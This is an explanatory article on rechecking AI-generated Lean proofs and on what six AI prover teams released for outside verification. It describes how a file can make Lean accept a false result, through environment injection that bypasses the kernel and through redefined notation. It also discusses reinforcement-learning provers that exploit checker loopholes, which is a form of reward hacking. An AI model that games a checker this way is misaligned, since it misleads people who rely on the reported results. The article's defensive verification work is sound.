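# Independent replay of released AI proofs in Lean and Mathlib

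## Lean proofs and what it means to recheck one

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant. People, and now AI models, write definitions, statements and proofs in it, and a computer checks them. Leonardo de Moura created it, and Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) dates its introduction to 2013. Its users have since built Mathlib, a large shared library of formalized mathematics that most Lean proofs import. Since 2024, AI laboratories have reported mathematical results as Lean proofs. Systems that produce them include Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, DeepSeek-Prover, Kimina-Prover, Goedel-Prover, ByteDance's Seed-Prover and Harmonic's Aristotle. Lean proofs are attractive because a reader who trusts neither the model nor the company behind it can, in principle, check the proof by running it through Lean.

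The reader needs the proof artifact, which is the set of files that the laboratory releases as evidence. It must include the complete Lean source, the exact statement and a version pin, which records the Lean release and the state of Mathlib that the proof needs. The reader also needs to know what a successful run of Lean establishes, which is less than most people assume. A recheck is a full outside test of an artifact. It has several parts because a Lean proof can go wrong in several places.

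### From source text to a checked theorem

Lean's *Tactics*, a chapter of the official tutorial, uses a theorem small enough to follow all the way through. With its two assumptions rewritten as implications, it looks like this:

```
theorem test (p q : Prop) : p → q → p ∧ q ∧ p := by
  intro hp hq
  apply And.intro
  exact hp
  apply And.intro
  exact hq
  exact hp
```

Its first line is the statement that, for any two propositions p and q, if both hold, then "p and q and p" holds. Lean treats a proposition as a type and its proofs as the values of that type.

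Everything after `by` is a script of tactics, commands that tell Lean how to build the proof. The line `intro hp hq` assumes a proof of p and a proof of q and names them hp and hq. That leaves one goal, which Lean parses as p ∧ (q ∧ p). The rule `And.intro` builds a proof of "A and B" from a proof of A and a proof of B, so applying it leaves two goals, p and q ∧ p. The line `exact hp` closes the first. The second `apply And.intro` splits the other goal into q and p, which the last two lines close.

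Lean does not keep this script as the proof. In a step called elaboration it turns the text into full terms in a much simpler core language, and running the tactics is part of that step. What comes out is a proof term:

```
fun p q hp hq => ⟨hp, hq, hp⟩
```

The angle brackets abbreviate `And.intro hp (And.intro hq hp)`. The term is a function that takes two propositions and a proof of each, and returns a proof of the conjunction. The tutorial also has a two-line script for the same theorem, and Lean produces the same term from it. The later steps therefore don't depend on which script Lean ran, whether a student or a neural network wrote it, or how many attempts it took.

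The term then goes to the kernel, the small part of Lean that checks every finished proof term against the rules of the logic. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing a kernel, describes the procedure. For a theorem, the kernel works out the type of the proof term and compares it with the statement. Here `And.intro hq hp` has type q ∧ p, and putting hp in front gives a term of type p ∧ (q ∧ p). The whole function therefore has the type "for all p and q, if p and if q, then p ∧ q ∧ p", which matches the statement, so the kernel accepts it. If a faulty tactic had put hq in the last place, the type would have been p ∧ q ∧ q, and the kernel would have rejected the term. Anyone can therefore write new tactics for Lean, however elaborate, because a bug in a tactic should produce an error message and never a false theorem.

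Once the kernel has accepted `test`, Lean adds it to the environment, the current collection of definitions, theorems and axioms, and later theorems can cite it by name. At the end of the file, Lean writes everything the file added to an olean file, the compiled form of the source. Lean's *Elaboration and Compilation*, a chapter of the reference manual, explains that terms are stored in this file just as they are in memory, so that Lean can load them directly with the command `import`. A proof that begins with `import Mathlib` therefore starts from an environment that already contains all of Mathlib, and Lean does not send any of it through the kernel a second time. Lean would be uncomfortable to work with otherwise, but this means that it accepts whatever an olean file contains without checking it.

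Imports also make a proof depend on particular versions of Lean and Mathlib. According to *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's guidelines for people announcing Lean proofs, Lean has a new release every month and Mathlib usually takes in many changes a day, with little guarantee that old code will keep working. A file shared on its own may compile only on its author's machine, and may fail even there a year later. The guidelines therefore call for a whole project, including the system files that specify the versions.

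### Axioms and the sorry placeholder

An axiom is a statement that the environment holds without a proof. Ordinary Mathlib proofs may use three standard axioms. `propext` makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. `Classical.choice` picks an element from any type that has one. A quotient groups related objects together, and `Quot.sound` makes those objects equal in the quotient.

Anyone can declare further axioms, and Lean cannot check whether they are consistent. The *Axioms* chapter of the Lean manual illustrates the danger with an axiom that asserts False, followed by a one-line proof that 2 = 5. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, because 2 = 5 follows from the axiom.

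An author who has not yet proved something can write the placeholder `sorry` where the proof should go. Lean prints a warning and accepts the theorem using an axiom called `sorryAx`, from which anything follows. This is a sensible way to draft a long proof, but the warning appears only on the declaration that contains the `sorry`. A theorem that cites an unfinished lemma shows no warning in the editor. The command `#print axioms` reveals the gap by tracing everything a theorem relies on and listing each axiom it finds. It also lists an axiom for the tactic `native_decide`, which settles a claim by running compiled code, because the proof then depends on Lean's compiler as well as the kernel.

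### Four questions behind "verified in Lean"

*Understanding output of Lean web interface* (Grechuk, 2025) describes a situation that more and more mathematicians will face. Aristotle spent about 30 hours formalizing one of Grechuk's proofs and returned a file of Lean code. When pasted into Lean's web editor, the file produced the words "No goal" and 36 messages that looked like hints. It was unclear whether the code had compiled and, if it had, what else one had to check before calling the result certain.

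People say "verified in Lean" after establishing any one of four things, and a recheck has a separate task for each.

| Question | Task in the recheck |
|---|---|
| Did the file compile? | Rebuild the project with the Lean and Mathlib versions it names |
| Did the kernel accept the theorem? | Replay: send the stored declarations through the kernel again |
| Which axioms does the theorem use? | Axiom audit: list them and compare the list with those allowed |
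| Is it the theorem that the problem called for? | Statement comparison against a trusted statement, which a person has read |

Compiling is the weakest of these checks. A file whose only theorem ends in `sorry` compiles, with a warning. A project can also build without error and without compiling the file that contains the main theorem, because nothing in the project imports it. The community guidelines list this as a separate check. *AXLE* (2026), a paper on a cloud service that checks Lean proofs in bulk, adds that Lean lets users define their own macros, tactics and axioms, any of which can let a file compile without proving what its author intended.

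A proof that compiles has normally been accepted by the kernel, since the ordinary routes into the environment pass through it. In 2025, however, some proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 compiled even though a bug had kept the theorem out of the environment. Replay alone would not have settled that case. *OEIS Open* (2026), a study of AI proofs of conjectures about integer sequences, notes that the official replay tool, lean4checker, certifies that an environment is sound, but that whether it contains the intended theorem has to be checked separately.

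The axioms a proof depends on can be listed, and readers can reasonably differ over which ones they accept. *Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture* (2026), a paper on finite fields, is a good example of how to report them. Its main theorem depends on the three standard axioms and four others. Two of the four state results that the paper cites but does not prove in Lean. The other two require trust in the compiler, because 25 small checking programs carry out large finite computations outside the kernel. Using these axioms is not improper, and the paper states everything a reader has to trust, but a benchmark that allows only the three standard axioms would reject the proof.

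A proof can pass replay even when its statement doesn't mean what it appears to mean. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives a two-line file in which Lean accepts the theorem 1 + 0 = 0. The first line makes Lean read the plus sign on natural numbers as multiplication, so the kernel is correctly checking an easy proof of 1 × 0 = 0. The file builds, replay passes, and the axiom list is clean, but Lean still displays the theorem as 1 + 0 = 0.

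A machine can catch this trick by comparing the theorem, and every definition it depends on, with a trusted copy that someone else wrote. No machine comparison helps if the trusted copy is wrong. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) notes that "the kernel only checks proofs, not statements." A statement with a missing hypothesis or an off-by-one bound, which Lean users call misformalized, may have a short, valid but worthless proof. The mathematician Terence Tao warned in February 2026 that subtle errors of this kind let a claim go through on a technicality, and that the risk grows when an AI has written the statement as well as the proof. Only a person who knows both the mathematics and Lean can rule out such errors, by reading the statement, which is usually short even when the proof runs to thousands of lines.

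### Why a laboratory's own check is not enough

A laboratory that announces a Lean proof has presumably run Lean on it already. It may seem fussy to do so again.

One reason to do so is that the laboratory's checking program may be faulty, or may check less than an outsider would want. Training a prover requires checking enormous numbers of candidate proofs, and thorough checks are slow. In the discussion that Rute started, Chris Bailey, who wrote an independent Lean checker in Rust, argued that replaying a full environment suits high-profile results but not a training loop. The *AXLE* paper openly acknowledges trading thoroughness for speed. Its main tool assumes that every declaration already in the environment got there by the normal, kernel-checked route, and does not recheck it. The paper reports that this is rarely an issue with typical AI-generated proofs, and it names stricter tools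 for anyone who needs them. The trade seems reasonable for bulk work, but it is a poor one for a result that a company announces publicly, because a single slow check is little trouble and an error could do serious damage.

Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse. A model tries many outputs, and training strengthens those that earn a reward, which for a prover means those that the checking program passes. A false proof that exploits a loophole in that program therefore earns the same reward as a valid one. The pseudonymous GasStationManager, who wrote the checking tool SafeVerify, argued in the same discussion that a model that explores for long enough will probably find such a loophole and keep using it. Rute noted that this doesn't require the model to plan a deception, only millions of more or less random attempts and a reward for those that work. Bailey was less sure how much the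 DeepSeek bug had harmed training, rather than just inflating the reported results. But even if it only inflated the results, the laboratory's program has already passed the proofs that reach the public. An outsider needs a different, stricter check, because running the same program again would reveal very little.

The last reason, unrelated to training, is that a Lean file is also a program, which Lean runs while checking it. *PSA about trusting Lean proofs* (Limperg, 2023), a post on the Lean community's chat forum, showed how easily this allows cheating. A few lines of code can add a "theorem" directly to the environment without sending it to the kernel. Lean treats everything in the environment as already checked by the kernel, so a later proof can cite the bogus theorem without causing an error. Limperg's example was a proof of False. Kevin Buzzard, who was working on a Lean proof of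 Fermat's Last Theorem, ran the axiom listing on the example, and it reported no axioms. Buzzard asked what would happen if someone accused the Fermat project of cheating this way.

Participants disagreed about the remedy. Arthur Adjedj wanted Lean to let users add declarations only through the kernel. Adam Topaz objected that control over everything is one of the attractions of Lean 4, the current version. Eric Wieser pointed out that even if nobody is dishonest, badly written automation could add unchecked declarations by accident. Mario Carneiro, who had known of the trick for some time, did not regard it as a soundness bug, because the file bypasses the check and leaves the logic untouched. Carneiro advised thinking of Lean as a compiler that outputs proofs, and leaving the checking to a small separate program that never runs the author's code. De Moura promised that Lean's developers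 would supply one. Within a day another participant had a prototype that replayed the declarations through the kernel and rejected Limperg's example.

This is why a recheck should include replay, and Lean's developers now routinely apply the same reasoning to AI output. The validation section of the official Lean manual distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious to set how much checking they need, not to imply that anyone meant to deceive. The manual adds that building a malicious file can compromise the computer it runs on, making later checks on that computer unreliable. The strictest procedure therefore builds the proof inside a sandbox and replays it outside.

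Even a strict check of this sort requires some trust. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI systems on conjectures of Paul Erdős, accepts a proof only after such a check, and it lists the kernel, the comparison tool and the sandbox as the parts one must still trust. The kernel's record is good but not perfect. Carneiro (2024) reported in *Lean4Lean* that Lean 4 had introduced some soundness bugs, which is one reason to run a second, independently written checker.

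### Rechecking a proof and reproducing a score

Rechecking a released proof starts from a fixed set of files, whereas running the model again tests whether it can find a proof. A recheck needs no access to the model and usually no special hardware, and two people who use the same versions should get the same result. It does not matter how the proof was produced. *Resolvent Components* states that the correctness of its own formal proof does not depend on how the Lean code was written.

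Reproducing a model's score takes much more work than rechecking its proofs. The score is typically the share of problems in a benchmark for which the model finds a proof within some number of attempts. The benchmark miniF2F, for instance, has 488 formalized school and olympiad problems, 244 of them for testing. To reproduce a score on the test problems, an outsider needs the model or paid access to it, the same prompts and search procedure, and enough computing power for the same number of attempts. Because the search is partly random, the new run will produce different proofs and probably a slightly different total.

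Rechecking released proofs is no substitute for rerunning the model, or vice versa. Suppose a laboratory reports solving 200 of 244 problems and releases all 200 proofs. A clean recheck shows that those 200 theorems have valid proofs, but not how many attempts the model needed, whether a person helped, or whether the model had seen similar proofs in training. If a second run solves only 190, that does not affect the validity of the original 200 proofs. If the laboratory publishes the score but withholds the proofs, an outsider who obtains the model can still try to reproduce the score but has no proofs to recheck.

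## What each of the six AI provers released

The six teams have published very different amounts of material for outsiders to recheck. DeepSeek and the Kimina-Prover team released a Lean file for every problem they counted as solved in the test half of miniF2F. Google DeepMind scored AlphaProof on two large benchmarks but has published nine of its proofs. The files taken to be the miniF2F proofs from Goedel-Prover's second version contain no proofs.

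What the developers released depended partly on what they were announcing. A benchmark score covers dozens or hundreds of proofs that few people will read, and a developer can report the score without publishing any of them. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students, has only six problems, so people can look at each solution. Google DeepMind, ByteDance and Harmonic all published Lean solutions when they announced olympiad results.

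### Proofs behind the miniF2F scores

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on April 30, 2025. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the larger of the two models proved 217 of the 244 test problems in miniF2F, with up to 8,192 attempts at each. It also reports proofs of 222 of the 244 validation problems. DeepSeek collected 220 of these while using the validation problems in training, and found the other two by making a further 8,192 attempts at each problem still unsolved.

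The DeepSeek-Prover V2 proofs are in a zip archive in the model's GitHub repository. On the day of the release, Jiang (2025) started a thread about it, *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, on the Lean community's chat forum. Within two days, another participant, Deming Xu, had unpacked the archive and counted 217 test proofs and 222 validation proofs, which match the numbers in the paper.

The archive is a folder of Lean files, one per problem, so Xu had to create a Lean project for them before building them together. Finding the exact statements also took some thought, because several versions of miniF2F exist. DeepSeek had used the Kimina team's corrected version and made three more corrections. When GasStationManager, the author of SafeVerify, asked which statements to check the proofs against, Thomas Zhu suggested taking DeepSeek's files and replacing each proof with `sorry`. This method can find a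 missing or broken proof, but it cannot reveal a statement that was already wrong in DeepSeek's file.

The version information is adequate, but a reader has to piece it together. Ren and colleagues name Lean 4.9.0, which was about nine months old by then, and the testing environment of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a model from August 2024. Auguste Poiroux traced that environment to a modified copy of Mathlib in a personal GitHub account. Xu used the official Mathlib from the same period instead, and nearly everything compiled. The V1.5 repository also contains the program DeepSeek used to check its proofs. Huajian Xin, who had worked on V1.5, linked to it in the discussion and explained that it relied on Lean's warning messages. Few laboratories publish their checking program, and having it lets a rechecker see which faults the original check could have missed.

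The archive has changed since Xu counted it. When DeepSeek revised the paper in the summer of 2025, it removed one validation proof that was invalid. *ProofGate*, a 2026 audit by Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu of the public proofs from three provers, therefore found 438 DeepSeek proofs instead of 439. Anyone who publishes a recheck of this archive should record which copy they used.

The archive covers only miniF2F, but DeepSeek also claimed proofs in four other benchmarks. The scores in the paper work out to 49 proofs in PutnamBench plus another 13 by the smaller model, 69 in the undergraduate benchmark ProofNet, 12 in the combinatorics benchmark CombiBench, and 192 in DeepSeek's own ProverBench. Apart from a few examples printed in the paper, none of these 335 claimed proofs is in the public release.

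Project Numina, a nonprofit that builds open AI for mathematics, and the Kimi team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI built Kimina-Prover and released a preview in April 2025. Ren and colleagues list its largest model, with 72 billion parameters, at 80.74% on the miniF2F test problems, which is 197 of 244. Yang and colleagues found 197 Kimina proofs to audit, so the public files cover the whole score. They were able to check the proofs against the Mathlib revision that the Kimina team had specified. Eleven of the proofs use `native_decide`, so accepting them requires trusting Lean's compiler.

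A later Kimina-Prover used reinforcement learning during proof search. *Solving Formal Math Problems by Decomposition and Iterative Reflection* (2025) cites it separately from the preview. This later prover does not seem to have come with any new proof files. Yang and colleagues set out to audit every proof the three teams had made public, and their total of 635 consists of 438 from DeepSeek and 197 from Kimina.

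The Goedel-Prover group, based largely at Princeton University, released its first model in February 2025, along with about 29,700 Lean proofs of problems from Lean Workbook, a large collection of formalized contest problems. The paper on the second model, *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025), followed in August. Its abstract in the proceedings of ICLR, a machine learning conference, reports that the larger model solves 88.1% of miniF2F with 32 attempts per problem, or about 215 of the 244 test problems, and 90.4% when it may correct its own failed proofs. The abstract also claims 86 solved PutnamBench problems and ends with a GitHub address for the group's models, code and data.

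A reader could easily take "data" to include the proofs. When Yang and colleagues opened the miniF2F files, however, they found only the benchmark's own statements, each with `sorry` where the proof should be. They concluded that the release contained no proofs that anyone could audit, and noted that the paper does not say so explicitly. A file of this kind looks like the following made-up example:

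```
theorem sample_problem (x : ℝ) (h : 2 * x + 1 = 7) : x = 3 := by
  sorry
```

The prover receives this as input and has to replace the last line. Anyone who wants to run the model on miniF2F needs these files, so they belong in the repository, but they are not evidence for the score. Lean only gives a warning for `sorry`, so someone who compiled all 244 files and counted the errors could mistakenly report that every problem had passed, a better result than the group itself claims. An axiom audit would prevent this.

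The rest of the release is in good order. Goedel-LM's *Goedel Prover V2 8B*, the official page for the smaller model, specifies Lean 4.9 and the matching Mathlib and explains how to install them. A reader can set up the right software but has no published proofs to check. Since the models are public, an outsider could run one and collect new proofs, but these would not be the proofs behind the published 88.1%. The group could fix this at any time by uploading the original proofs, and a search of the files for `sorry` would show whether it had.

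### Olympiad solutions

AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 olympiad, and that July Google DeepMind published the Lean solutions on web pages, with human-written comments between the lines of code to help readers. The full paper came out in *Nature* in November 2025. Eric Wieser, one of its authors, opened a forum thread about it, *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (Wieser, 2025), and explained there that the paper's olympiad code is effectively the 2024 code with the comments removed so that each proof would fit on a page.

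The supplement to the paper, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, prints six more proofs, one for an olympiad problem from 2020 and five for Putnam problems. The olympiad problem takes four numbers a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 with sum 1 and asks for a proof that

(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) · aᵃ bᵇ cᶜ dᵈ < 1.

AlphaProof's proof has two steps and could be typed out by hand with some patience. The first step applies the weighted inequality between geometric and arithmetic means, using the four numbers as their own weights, which gives aᵃ bᵇ cᶜ dᵈ ≤ a² + b² + c² + d². The second proves that (a + 2b + 3c + 4d)(a² + b² + c² + d²) is less than 1 by calling `nlinarith`, a tactic for polynomial inequalities, with the cubes of a few differences as hints.

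The nine released proofs are a small fraction of those Google DeepMind claims for AlphaProof. Hubert and colleagues report solve rates on formal-imo, a benchmark of past olympiad problems. With the largest computing budget, 500 days on one of Google's TPU chips for each problem, AlphaProof solved 72.6% of the algebra problems, 75.7% of the number theory and 20.3% of the combinatorics. The proofs behind these rates are not public. The developers also chose which nine to release, so even if all nine passed a recheck, that would be little evidence of how often the others are sound.

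A reader who doubts one of the scores cannot check it. In February 2026 Thomas Moulin asked in Wieser's thread why a chart in the paper marks problem 2 of the 2024 olympiad as unsolved, although the paper also prints AlphaProof's complete proof of it. Nobody had offered an explanation by the end of that month, though there may well be a simple one. If Moulin had had the proof files, he could have looked up what was counted in the chart.

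Google DeepMind published the problem statements in *The formal-imo benchmark*, a public repository of olympiad problems in Lean, some written at Google and others adapted from miniF2F and Mathlib. The repository is also the best record of the software versions AlphaProof used. Timothy Chow copied one of the Putnam proofs from the supplement into a current version of Lean and got an error at `field_simp`, a tactic for clearing fractions that had since been rewritten in Mathlib. He had to ask Wieser, a co-author, where to find the original versions. Wieser replied that the repository's earliest commit shows which Lean version the paper used, and that the paper links to the exact version of PutnamBench, which implies a Lean and Mathlib version as well.

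ByteDance and Harmonic both announced results from the 2025 olympiad. *Seed-Prover* (2025), the paper on ByteDance's system, reports full solutions to five of the six problems. A Lean recheck can cover at most four of them, because ByteDance solved the fifth, a geometry problem, outside Lean. It considered Lean's support for geometry too limited and used a separate program, Seed-Geometry, which solved the problem in two seconds after a person had translated it into the program's own language. Joseph Myers, an olympiad coordinator who also formalizes its problems in Lean, argued that geometry solutions of this type should count as informal.

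The Seed-Prover paper's project page is a GitHub repository that contains the olympiad proofs. Lean users were comparing them with Harmonic's by the end of July 2025. Seed-Prover writes named lemmas and then a main theorem that uses them, and a proof can exceed 1,000 lines. The sample proof in the paper ends with the command `#print axioms`, so anyone who compiles the file sees which axioms the proof uses.

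ByteDance's benchmark claims have since grown much larger than its olympiad result. The first paper reports proving 78.1% of past olympiad problems and just over half of PutnamBench. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (December 2025) raises the PutnamBench figure to 88% of 660 problems. It also reports 80% and 33% on two sets of 100 problems at graduate level and beyond, and 11 of the 12 problems from that month's Putnam competition, for a total of about 700 claimed proofs. The paper specifies Lean 4.22.0 and a fixed commit of Mathlib. It links to the same repository as the first paper, but the link does not establish that all of these proofs are there. Rechecking the PutnamBench score would require about 580 files, so the first step is to count how many the repository contains.

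Seed-Prover 1.5 sends Lean one lemma at a time and stores each lemma that passes, so it assembles the complete file from parts that Lean accepted at different times. The parts should fit together, and compiling the finished file from scratch is an easy way to check.

Harmonic presented Aristotle's results in a livestream on July 28, 2025, and Meiburg (2025, *Harmonic*) posted the address of the GitHub repository on the Lean forum at the same time. Harmonic reported solving every problem except the sixth. It released a whole Lean project, and Martin Dvořák found that everything built, even though the automatic build on GitHub was failing. He was also pleased that the project gave a complete theorem for every problem, so readers could inspect how Harmonic had formalized it.

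The repository has one set of files with only the statements and another with the solutions, which should let a reader study the short file and have a machine compare it with the long one. Bhavik Mehta noticed that the statements in the two sets did not match. Mehta also found that the main file did not import the solutions, so the usual build from the project's top folder compiled none of them and could succeed even if the olympiad proofs were wrong.

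Some solutions still contained `exact?`, a command that searches the library for something that finishes the current goal. Authors normally replace the command with what it finds. AlphaProof's 2024 solutions had a similar leftover, the command `hint`, which tries a list of tactics. A proof containing either command can be valid, but Lean repeats the search each time someone compiles the file, and the result may differ in another version of Mathlib. Three of Harmonic's proofs, one for problem 3 and two alternatives for problem 4, also rely on `native_decide`.

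Tudor Achim, Harmonic's chief executive, posted the Lean statement of the unsolved sixth problem in the thread after Myers asked for it. Achim also explained that a separate system had supplied the answers that appear in the other statements. Harmonic had no more to share about how that system worked.

Myers also asked Harmonic to commit to disclosing the problems it had tried and failed to solve if Aristotle ever solved an open problem. Andy Jiang thought this was an odd demand, like asking a mathematician after a talk about all the questions they had not managed to answer. Myers replied that a company whose stated goal is mathematical superintelligence should let people compare its success rate with their own, and that publishing only successes biases the record. David Michael Roberts added that customers who pay by use would want to know how many attempts a solution takes. Myers and Roberts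 have the better case when a company is advertising what its system can do, but a list of failures would not help anyone recheck a proof.

*Aristotle* (Achim, Best and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the system, followed that October. By then it was becoming harder to say what Harmonic had released, because outsiders could use Aristotle themselves. Achim had encouraged forum members to sign up and try it on their own problems. When Aristotle formalized Grechuk's proof, the Lean file went to Grechuk, who had to decide what to publish and how to check it. Readers can't expect a central archive of such proofs, and how easy each one is to recheck depends on its owner.

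### PutnamBench and the fear of leakage

Four of the six developers report PutnamBench scores that are high or, in DeepSeek's case, were a record at the time, but their PutnamBench proofs are much harder to obtain than those for miniF2F or the olympiad. One reason is concern that published proofs will leak into training data. Language models train on text from the web, so if Lean proofs of benchmark problems are posted there, a later model may have seen them and may reproduce them from memory. Its score would then be weak evidence that it can prove anything new.

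Wieser said that Google DeepMind had deliberately printed its Putnam proofs in a PDF instead of releasing them as plain text to avoid leakage. George Tsoukalas, who maintains PutnamBench, had previously expressed concern about leakage. Others in the Lean community take the same care. When Xu posted part of one miniF2F proof to show what was wrong with it, Xu cut some lines to avoid leaking them.

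The worry about training data is reasonable, but publishing proofs in a PDF does little to address it. Companies that gather training data can extract text from PDFs, and Chow copied a whole proof out of this one. The format does make proofs harder to check, because Lean uses line breaks and indentation to work out a proof's structure, and typesetting or copying can easily damage both. For example, the DeepSeek paper prints two Putnam proofs by the smaller model, neither of which is valid, and one of them would not compile at all. Zhu could see that its indentation was wrong but, without the original file, could not tell whether the model had written it that way or someone had made a mistake when preparing the PDF.

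Leakage explains only the format of five of AlphaProof's proofs. Hubert and colleagues report that AlphaProof solved 64.3% of the analysis problems and 66.7% of the number theory problems in their Putnam test set at the largest budget, but readers cannot get the rest of those proofs in any format.

A zip archive offers similar protection without damaging the files. DeepSeek released its miniF2F proofs this way, and forum members consider this good etiquette. After RexWang uploaded the DeepSeek proofs to GitHub as ordinary files, along with the results of a recheck, Jason Rute objected that solutions to most of a benchmark should not be there unzipped. He considered this much worse than posting a few isolated examples. RexWang replaced the files with a zip archive and rewrote the repository's history to remove the plain text there too. A company that wanted to train on the proofs could easily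 unpack the archive, but zipping them guards against accidental collection, which is the more likely danger. Anyone rechecking the proofs still gets exactly the files that the model produced.

For PutnamBench, DeepSeek instead sent its proofs privately to Tsoukalas, which keeps them off the web. Tsoukalas ran all 49 through SafeVerify and read them against the original problems, then reduced the count to 47 because two of the statements were easier than they should have been. Everyone else waited about five weeks for the result. On May 6, Kevin Buzzard was about to give a talk in Oxford and asked how many PutnamBench problems DeepSeek had really solved. Rute expected the number to be close to 49 but had to answer that nobody outside knew. Other people still have only Tsoukalas's report, so they cannot run a second checker on the proofs or look for a fault that SafeVerify might have missed.

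Private checking makes most sense when a benchmark is new and models solve little of it. That was true of PutnamBench in early 2025, when solving 49 problems was a huge improvement on the previous best, but by December ByteDance was reporting 88%. Once a system has solved nearly all of a benchmark, the benchmark no longer distinguishes well between the strongest provers, so leaked solutions do less harm. Publishing the proofs also becomes more useful, because a score of 88% depends on several hundred of them, too many for a volunteer maintainer to read closely. A zip archive of the proofs now seems the better choice for PutnamBench as well.

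### What there is to recheck

In the table, "complete" means that public Lean files cover every proof behind the result in that row, "partial" means that they cover some, and "not recheckable" means that there are no public proofs for it.

| System | Claimed results | Public proof files | Lean and Mathlib versions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | Three problems at the 2024 olympiad; solve rates on formal-imo and a Putnam test set | Nine proofs, on web pages (2024) and in PDFs (2025) | Recoverable from the formal-imo repository and a PutnamBench link | Partial: olympiad solutions yes, benchmark scores no |
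| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 217 test and 222 validation problems in miniF2F; 49 in PutnamBench, later corrected to 47 | Zip archive of 439 miniF2F proofs, now 438; PutnamBench proofs went privately to the maintainer | Lean 4.9.0, with Mathlib from the same period | Partial: complete for the miniF2F test score |
| Kimina-Prover, 72B preview | 197 test problems in miniF2F | 197 proofs | Mathlib revision specified | Complete for this score; no proofs found from later models |
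| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 88.1% to 90.4% on miniF2F; 86 problems in PutnamBench | Statements ending in `sorry` | Lean 4.9 and the matching Mathlib | Not recheckable, as of the 2026 audit |
| Seed-Prover and Seed-Prover 1.5 | Five problems at the 2025 olympiad; 88% of PutnamBench | Olympiad proofs on GitHub, except for geometry, which was solved outside Lean | Lean 4.22.0 for version 1.5 | Partial: count the benchmark files before relying on the scores |
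| Aristotle | Five problems at the 2025 olympiad | Lean project on GitHub, with separate statement files that do not match the solutions | Supplied as a project that builds | Complete for the olympiad solutions written in Lean; later proofs are mostly in users' hands |

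## Rebuilding the Lean and Mathlib versions a proof needs

DeepSeek's miniF2F proofs produce dozens of errors in an up-to-date copy of Lean, although almost every proof in the archive is valid. A recheck therefore begins with finding and installing the Lean and Mathlib versions the proofs need. This work is more tedious than difficult, but a rechecker who uses the wrong version may report a laboratory's valid proofs as invalid.

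### Why a correct proof stops compiling

Lean reruns a proof script each time someone compiles the file. The script refers to Mathlib lemmas by name and relies on tactics behaving as they did when the author ran it. Mathlib's maintainers change both constantly. *Growing Mathlib* (2025), a paper on maintaining the library, calls generalizations, reorganizations and syntax changes "exceedingly common".

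Renaming is the most common cause of trouble. Mathlib used to write the absolute value of a complex number as `Complex.abs z` and now uses the general notation ‖z‖. *FormalRx* (2026), a study of errors in formalized statements, describes a statement about complex numbers on the unit circle that failed to compile under Lean 4.24.0 only because it used the old name. Sums that began `∑ i in` also failed, because newer versions require `∑ i ∈`.

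Mathlib deprecates an old name before removing it, so for a while the name still works but produces a warning. This doesn't help when a whole file moves, because Lean processes imports before it checks for deprecated names and stops at the old import.

Proofs broken by changes to tactics are harder to repair. The tactic `simp` simplifies a goal using a large collection of lemmas. After an update, it may leave a slightly different goal, causing the next line of the proof, written for the old goal, to fail. Lean's own defaults also change. The release notes for Lean 4.33.0, from August 2026, describe a new default for comparing expressions as the change most likely to need attention when porting.

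Lean may also parse the same text differently, since a change in an operator's precedence changes how Lean groups the parts of a formula. Notation can clash as well. In *Suggested formalization conventions*, a discussion of how to state olympiad problems, Myers (2025) first recommended importing only the parts of Mathlib that a problem needs. Eric Wieser objected that any later split of a Mathlib file would break such imports. Wieser also posted a short example with factorials that compiled with two small imports but gave a syntax error when all of Mathlib was imported. Myers later switched to importing everything.

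Lean limits how much work it will do on a declaration before stopping. An author can change the limits with a line in the file. A proof that barely fits within a default limit may exceed it after an update, even if every lemma and tactic in it still works.

### How quickly Lean proofs age

Formal proofs in any proof assistant can stop working over time. Martens, Tosch and colleagues found in *Is truth futureproof?* (2026) that several proofs from five to ten years ago no longer run without repairs. Luan, Sanan and colleagues studied the same problem in Isabelle, an older proof assistant, in *Why the Proof Fails in Different Versions of Theorem Provers* (2025).

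Upgrades can break Lean proofs within weeks. The best figures come from *Lean Pool* (Ilin, 2026), a paper on an archive of formalized mathematics that AI agents keep up to date. For each upgrade, Ilin counted how many projects stopped compiling, before any repairs were made.

| Upgrade | Projects tested | Stopped compiling | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.30.0-rc2 to 4.31.0-rc1 | 59 | 44 | 75% |
| 4.31.0-rc1 to 4.32.0-rc1 | 91 | 58 | 64% |
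| 4.32.0-rc1 to 4.33.0-rc1 | 143 | 100 | 70% |
| 4.33.0-rc1 to 4.33.0-rc2 | 145 | 19 | 13% |
| 4.33.0-rc2 to 4.34.0-rc1 | 148 | 3 | 2% |
| 4.34.0-rc1 to 4.34.0 | 191 | 97 | 51% |

Version numbers are a poor guide to how much an upgrade will break. Moving from the Lean 4.34.0 release candidate (a trial version, marked "rc") to the final 4.34.0 release broke half the archive. Mathlib changes along with Lean in these upgrades.

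A single competition proof is more likely to compile under a different Lean version than these projects, some of which run to tens of thousands of lines or more and can fail because of one bad line. *Lean Refactor* (2026), a paper on shortening proofs automatically, used only self-contained PutnamBench proofs to test its method on several Lean versions, because changing the version of a research project broke it regardless of what the method did.

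The Lean community runs a dashboard that tries to build projects against the newest Mathlib. In a 2026 snapshot, 12 of 19 projects failed. One of them, a computer science library, was only two days and 72 Mathlib changes behind. A single Mathlib change was the first to break three projects, on Fermat's Last Theorem, class field theory and sphere packing.

In *How close are we to semi-automated Mathlib bumping?*, Tao (2025) described updating a large project that was more than a month behind as "surprisingly painful" and called the gradual decay of unmaintained projects "Lean proof rot". The term is apt if it refers to the instructions for rebuilding the proofs, since their decay doesn't make the theorems doubtful.

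### The files that fix the versions

A well-packaged Lean project has three files that together determine its software.

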